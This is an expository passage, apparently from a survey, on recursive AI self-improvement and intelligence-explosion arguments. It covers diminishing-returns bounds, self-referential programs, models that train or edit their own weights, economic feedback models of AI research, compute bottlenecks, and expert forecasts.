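A compiler that makes programs faster can also process its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient and the second 3%. After a few more passes it stops improving, because its set of techniques is fixed.

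Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a general form of this argument. Let V₀ be the system's starting quality, B the highest quality it can reach with the changes available to it, and η₁, η₂ and so on the gains in successive rounds. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If quality starts at 0.6 and can't exceed 1, the system can gain 0.01 at most 40 times. The gains must eventually shrink toward zero unless B keeps rising, which requires new changes to come within reach. Even that may not be enough, because if new changes add 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, the total never exceeds 0.2.

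A new tool can make new changes possible. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, keep it, and use it to check fixes that it could not check before. Running several agents and picking the best answer only reaches the best agent's limit sooner, without raising that limit.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but it assumes that quality has a maximum. A test scored from 0 to 100% has one by definition, so its scores will level off even if the system's ability keeps growing. The argument also doesn't establish how high the maximum is.

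Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in practice. Two models revised their solutions to 55 software problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.029 for the stronger model and from 0.097 to 0.033 for the weaker one. Part of this decline was inevitable, because solved problems could not improve further and the remaining ones were harder.

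They also examined 401 sessions of real AI-assisted programming, in which each saved change tended to be about 77% as large as the one before. Changes also shrank in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed, where the figure was 86%, so leveling off is not specific to AI. A fixed set of reachable changes may not be the cause, since people usually make the big edits first and then polish. Software as a whole kept improving after those sessions ended, presumably because the programmers moved on to new problems and built new tools.

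Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate these explanations. It would keep the model fixed and give it four scaffolds of increasing power: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. If they are right, the more powerful scaffolds should let the agent solve old problems faster and also solve problems it could not solve before in any number of attempts.

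### Does self-improvement need self-reference?

Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement requires a minimum capacity for self-reference. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He believed there was a critical size below which machines could build only simpler ones.

His self-reproducing machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller, and a tape that describes all three. It works as follows:

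1. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape.
2. The constructor builds a new machine by following one copy as instructions.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine.

The machine both follows the tape as instructions and copies it, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Such a description would need another description inside it, and so on forever.

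Zhang and colleagues extend this from copying to improvement using a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. Let f be a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and edits the program's text accordingly. The theorem then guarantees that there is a program that does this to itself. The theorem supports Yudkowsky's reply to the objection that self-improvement is circular, but it doesn't guarantee that the edits will be any good.

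They also conjecture that a system can keep improving itself only if it contains a complete, usable description of itself. They prove a related result, but only for finite systems that receive no copy of their code from outside and can compute and carry out any edit to themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls outside the theorem because its agents can read their code from a file. Zhang and colleagues correctly regard this as dependence on outside help, but it hardly seems a handicap.

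A system also appears not to need complete self-knowledge to make any single improvement. The 27-billion-parameter model in Fan and colleagues' experiment improved itself after finding one useful pattern in its own network. But partial self-knowledge probably limits which changes a system can find. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that today's models are unreliable at predicting their own behavior and detecting their own errors. This looks like a matter of degree, but they leave open whether there is a sharp threshold.

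### Models that train their own weights

Changing the weights can raise a ceiling that no scaffold could get past, because it changes the model that does all the work, including the work of finding the next change. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL in which a model writes its own training material. One version learns facts from short passages:

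1. The model reads a passage and writes five different sets of notes, each listing implications of the text.
2. For each set, the system trains a copy of the model on the notes.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system trains the original model to write notes more like the most successful set.

The model initially answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's first attempts at notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, the model reached 47.0%, slightly more than it did with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is a modest second-order gain because it reflects an improvement in the model's ability to teach itself.

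Further rounds added little. Testing was also slow. Each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds to test, so a round of 50 passages with five sets each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

SEAL's top-level improver is still fixed. The model chooses only its training data and settings, and a fixed procedure applies them, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes. Zweiger and colleagues themselves describe SEAL as meta-learning. The agent in *SIA* (2026) has a wider choice and can either rewrite the scaffold or train the weights.

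The model in Fan and colleagues' study edits its weights directly, without training. Between stretches of work, it reads the record of its household tasks. In one session, it found that it had wasted 1,366 of its 4,418 steps by reaching the length limit before choosing an action. It then identified a direction in the network's internal activity that separated concise replies from cut-off ones, and wrote a few lines of code that used this direction to change one layer. The session took 7.7 hours on a single graphics processor.

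Before keeping the edit, the agent compared the old and new versions on 256 tasks set aside for the comparison. On other held-out tasks, the edited agent succeeded 45.2% of the time and the original 41.6%. This was the only edit it kept in four sessions. Fan and colleagues call the process recursive because each session starts with the weights left by the last one, but they don't report testing whether the edited agent was better at finding further edits.

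A model that learns only from its own output also faces model collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that successive models trained on earlier models' text lose variety, and that even a small share of such text can do damage. Rare knowledge is especially vulnerable. If a fact appears in one text in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact won't learn it, so the fact will also be missing from the text used to train the next model.

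Outside information can prevent this. People supplied SEAL's passages and questions, and the household simulation showed Fan and colleagues' agent whether it had completed a task. A model can write its own problems if something else checks the answers. Absolute Zero, one of the systems in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, checks them by running code. Zweiger and colleagues point out that when a model is also the judge, its progress depends on how well it can already evaluate answers.

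### Arguments that self-improvement must stop

Yampolskiy collected several arguments that self-improvement is limited or impossible. The one with the strongest claim is a proof by contradiction. It assumes that a program can't solve a certain problem but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if a program's abilities include those of every program it could ever become. By that definition a newborn baby can do calculus, so the argument doesn't rule out improvement in the ordinary sense.

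Mahoney showed that if a program produces all its successors without outside input, its information grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of versions, because the first program and the number n are enough to specify the nth version. After a million versions, the increase is about 20 bits, roughly the content of two or three typed letters. But this measures information, not ability. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine what perfect play is, yet finding the best moves takes enormous computation. A closed system could get much better at chess by computing more, though it could not discover facts about the outside world that way.

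A system may also be unable to understand itself well enough to improve itself. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and Yampolskiy suggests that a system might lose the ability to understand itself as it becomes more complex. A system also can't fit a full simulation of itself in its own memory with room left for the results. Existing agents partly avoid these problems by changing one component at a time and running the new version separately, but a system that never understood its overall design might miss the most valuable changes.

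Other limits are certain but distant. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do, and nobody can improve on perfect play in checkers, which is a solved game. Yampolskiy himself concludes that AI is probably very far from these limits, so self-improvement could still go well beyond human intelligence before reaching them.

Hall examined the broader question of whether any mind can improve itself without limit. Some AI researchers called the belief that one can the "bootstrap fallacy", because program after program, including EURISKO, had learned for a while and then stopped improving. Hall acknowledged that the evidence supported them. Chimpanzees learn but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and people don't show runaway growth in intelligence either. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, since fast learners rely on strong built-in assumptions that restrict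 what they can learn.

Hall nevertheless concluded that unlimited improvement is possible. His main example is the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways and die, but science as a whole keeps learning, partly because a few people pursue ideas that most of their colleagues reject. Hall thought that the average human mind may fall just short of what unlimited improvement requires, but that a machine with human-level intelligence would make it possible to build a machine that works like a whole community of scientists.

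Hall's example of science is a good reply to the claim that all learning systems must stall early, though science may still have a limit it hasn't reached. Science also constantly gets new information from experiments, and in Yudkowsky's terms it counts only as weak self-improvement, like the rest of human culture. The example is therefore better evidence that a varied group of researchers with access to the world can keep improving than that a single program rewriting itself in isolation can.

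## Why some expect a threshold, and why others do not

Hall concluded that a mind could improve itself without limit. Others also think that once AI becomes good enough at AI research, each gain will make the next one come sooner.

### Good's argument

The classic statement is I. J. Good's, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has three premises and a conclusion:

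1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the conclusion also requires repetition, with each machine designing the next. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good took this for granted. Even with repetition, the gains may shrink so quickly that their total stays small. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or part of the process becomes a bottleneck.

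Yudkowsky asked whether each improvement would lead to enough further improvements to sustain the process. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on how many further fissions each fission triggers. The process dies out if each improvement leads to 0.9994 others on average, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.0006.

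Just below the threshold, a chain of improvements can still be long, and just above it, growth can be slow. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more, a single improvement still leads to about 1,700 in total before the chain ends. If the average is 1.0006, the number of new improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double, which is 19 minutes at one round per second or 96 years at one round per month.

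### Threshold, speed and concentration

People often run together three claims about self-improvement:

- Threshold: above some strength of feedback, AI progress speeds up without any more people or chips.
- Speed: beyond that point, growth is fast enough to squeeze years of progress into months.
- Concentration: this happens in one system or company, which leaves the others behind.

The chain reaction with monthly rounds crosses a threshold but is slow. Progress could also be fast for a while without a threshold, if many AI researchers started work at once and then gradually ran out of ideas. And a whole industry could speed up together, with no company far ahead.

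The word "threshold" has two meanings here. Good used it for a level of ability, the point where a machine outdoes people at everything. In the economic models, it refers to how strongly progress in AI feeds back into further progress. AI could do all AI research, and so pass Good's threshold, while its progress slowed each year.

### A model of the feedback

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them, and the doubling after that takes 4.5 months, so progress fizzles out. If the next doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need 1.5 months, and each later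 doubling is faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

Economists write this more generally, with an equation adapted from models of technological progress:

Ȧ/A = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, measured here by how much research it can do on a fixed set of chips. Ȧ/A is its growth rate, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, doubling A cuts the growth rate by 29% if research effort stays the same.

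As long as people do the research, better software does not add researchers, so growth slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, S rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It therefore increases as the software improves only if:

r = λ/β > 1

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

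| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 93% as long | 11% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 45 months | 100 months |

With r at 1.2, the software improves a thousandfold in under four years, but its growth rate only doubles in that time. When r is just above the threshold, then, growth accelerates too slowly to count as an explosion. Taken literally, the model implies that A becomes infinite after about seven and a half years, which nobody expects. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far off these are.

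The switch from human to AI researchers could also bring a large one-time jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day. If one day of a researcher's work takes between 50,000 and 5 million tokens, that is enough for 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. With λ = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress 63-fold, if nothing else held it back. Eth and Davidson give a far lower ballpark figure, suggesting that the time for software to double in efficiency might fall from six months to one or two.

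Such a jump matters even if r is below 1. In their example with r = 0.7, the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### What the estimates of r show

Researchers estimate r by counting how many times software efficiency doubled in the past for each doubling of total research. Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this range with earlier results from computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and with later results. The later results include those of Davidson and Houlden (2025) and those of Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

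| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several fields of AI | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

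Most central estimates are above 1, but most of their ranges extend below 1. The underlying data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill, for example, measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses people in neighboring fields whose ideas contributed. Most studies measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them.

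Some errors bias estimates of r in a known direction. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better scaffolds, which makes them too low.

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup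 takes about three years. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ, which is just as uncertain.

### Two newer tests of the threshold

In the basic model, many weak researchers are equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing on those tasks.

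An intelligence explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, which means that each one's version of r must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. The company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks if only capability improves.

Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency, 0.92 in logarithmic terms, by the growth in research staff, 0.86, to get 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. If long tasks are as common in AI research as they are among METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold. In METR's newer figures, horizons double somewhat faster than Tadepalli assumed, which would raise the return further.

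He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, but Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which is more informative. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The cost of running models may matter more than whether they can do the work of researchers, which is the main subject of public debate.

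Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, before full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains about 6.5 points on this index when its training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, and that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort. Under these assumptions, the feedback loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

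Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI may not have been speeding up engineers at all. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is accurate, it amounts to ln(4)/16, or 9% per point. The gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold, so current feedback seems too weak to sustain acceleration without more people or chips. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest points are probably worth more than the first ones.

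This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. A company that keeps adding staff and chips can accelerate well before its AI could sustain that acceleration on its own.

### Experiments need chips

AI research needs both labor and computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

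How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A standard formula combines research labor L and computing power C as follows, here with equal weights:

S = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, no amount of labor can fully replace computing. If L and C both start at 1 and L grows without limit, S approaches 2^(−1/ρ). This ceiling is 32 when ρ = −0.2, 4 when ρ = −0.5, and 2 when ρ = −1. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure for ρ = −0.2, a speedup of about 30 from an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. That speedup would still allow 30 years of progress in one year, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

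Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labor and computing can replace each other in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, the two replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop acceleration. Their other model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the scale of the best current systems. In that model, labor and computing are close to perfect complements, so more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. Their data were limited, particularly on wages and on computing used for research.

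One reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. This helps less if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, because the same efficiency gain also allows larger models. A better reply is that researchers can often learn from small experiments. They already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve these predictions. It could also waste fewer experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the TasteVal study. None of this shows how much more researchers could learn from the same amount of computing.

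There is also evidence that software gains themselves depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues report work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model of how this could limit self-improvement:

C = min(A, T)·T

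Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing. If the company also doubles its training compute to 200, capability rises to 40,000. AI researchers with fixed hardware could then keep inventing better algorithms and get no benefit until more chips arrived. Estimates of r from a period of rapid growth in computing would not reveal this limit.

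The real relationship is probably less extreme, since algorithms have improved small models too. The world's AI computing capacity has also been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more hardware. This growth makes continued acceleration more likely, but chips take years to plan and build, which makes a sudden explosion less likely.

This objection seems the most likely to be decisive, and AI companies could do much to settle it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

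### How short a round can get

Ord examines a different limit, the time each pass through the loop takes. In the equation for Ȧ/A, improvements take effect continuously, but a company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and start using that model. A long training run alone can take three months.

In an early model by Ray Solomonoff, AI does the research behind each doubling of computer speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings occur within that period.

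Ord proved that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if rounds of self-improvement shrink toward zero length fast enough. If a round can never take less than a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Such a minimum rules out a mathematical singularity but not an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. Twelve rounds that each double capability would multiply it by 4,096, and growth can still be faster than exponential if the gain per round keeps rising. Companies can also shorten rounds by improving a model's scaffold or giving it extra training instead of training a new one from scratch.

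Ord adds that most of these models describe a growing supply of AI labor, not rising intelligence. Assuming that a company only runs more copies of its AI may be more cautious, since the company could also make the AI smarter, but nobody has a good measure of what an increase in intelligence is worth.

### Hanson on many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. They disagreed about how concentrated growth would be, but Hanson did not object to the idea that it could be fast. In *Economics of the Singularity*, published the same year, he argued that machines able to do human work could make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of years.

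Hanson thinks most progress comes from many small innovations rather than a few deep insights. People in different firms and countries find these innovations, then copy, sell and combine them. A single project that improved itself in isolation would have to outpace everyone else combined, without using their discoveries. He therefore expects AI to advance more like an economy, with many participants improving together.

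Yudkowsky replied that intelligence may be an exception. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a fairly small set of changes, yet only humans built a civilization. An AI that made a comparable change to its own design could use it immediately, without waiting for trade or evolution to spread it.

Much of the recent evidence supports Hanson's view that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements. The 77 records of the NanoGPT speedrun built on one another in small steps, and AlphaEvolve's savings at Google were mostly around one percent each. But a company with millions of AI researchers could make such improvements in-house and keep them secret, so they don't have to be spread across an economy.

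A small lead could also become more important. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models with freely downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. It is unclear whether the lag would stay the same, because the followers would also have better AI.

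### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is a strong claim with little evidence behind it. He argues that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field, that the slowest step often limits progress, and that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear improvement in what computers can do, for example in chess ratings.

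His best-known evidence comes from computer chips. By 2014, keeping up the usual pace of improvement took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. But r already includes the effect of diminishing returns, and the same example can support the other side, because it shows that a field with steep diminishing returns can still be far above the threshold of 1. Research effort doubled about four times while the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times, a ratio of roughly 5. This ratio overstates the case for AI software, since the measure of research effort covers spending on equipment as well as people, and an AI working on fixed hardware would get no new equipment.

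Linear improvement does not necessarily defeat the case for a threshold either. The Epoch index rises by a fixed number of points each time computing is multiplied by a fixed factor, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. The outcome depends on how much research each extra point makes possible, and the 15% threshold is derived from that. Thorstad is still right to ask for evidence, however. There was none in Good's day, and current estimates are too imprecise to show which side of the threshold AI would fall on.

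### Institutions and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organizations, who have to change how they work before they can benefit. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

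One answer is that AI research faces few of these delays. It is almost entirely digital, and a company can give a new model to its own staff on the day training ends. Hospitals and courts may take years to adopt AI, but this does not slow the next training run. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Until recently, he expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. He changed his view partly because of AI's progress in mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to check.

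Cunningham and colleagues show how both sides could be right. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore speed up its own development, mathematics and programming, while its effects on most other work grew much more slowly. Or a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly make it useful elsewhere.

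Institutions can also slow the self-improvement loop directly. At least 20 American data center projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, and governments could restrict how companies use AI in research. If experiments need ever more chips, such obstacles would slow AI research as well as the adoption of AI.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The largest survey to ask about rapid self-driven progress is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 edition, whose figures on this question appear to be the latest published, had 2,778 respondents who had published at major AI venues. It asked some of them to assess the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five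 years. Just over half thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third called that likely.

The question covers all technology, so someone could reject the argument and still expect an explosion in AI software alone. It is also worded to claim only that the feedback "could" have this effect. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased toward alarming views, while AI Impacts maintains that critics underestimate how robust its methods are. The answers also predate the coding agents that now do much of the work at AI companies.

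In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Cunningham and colleagues report the answers to a related question, about the chance of a tripling by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Eighteen people are too few to represent a field, and they answered more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already doubled in speed.
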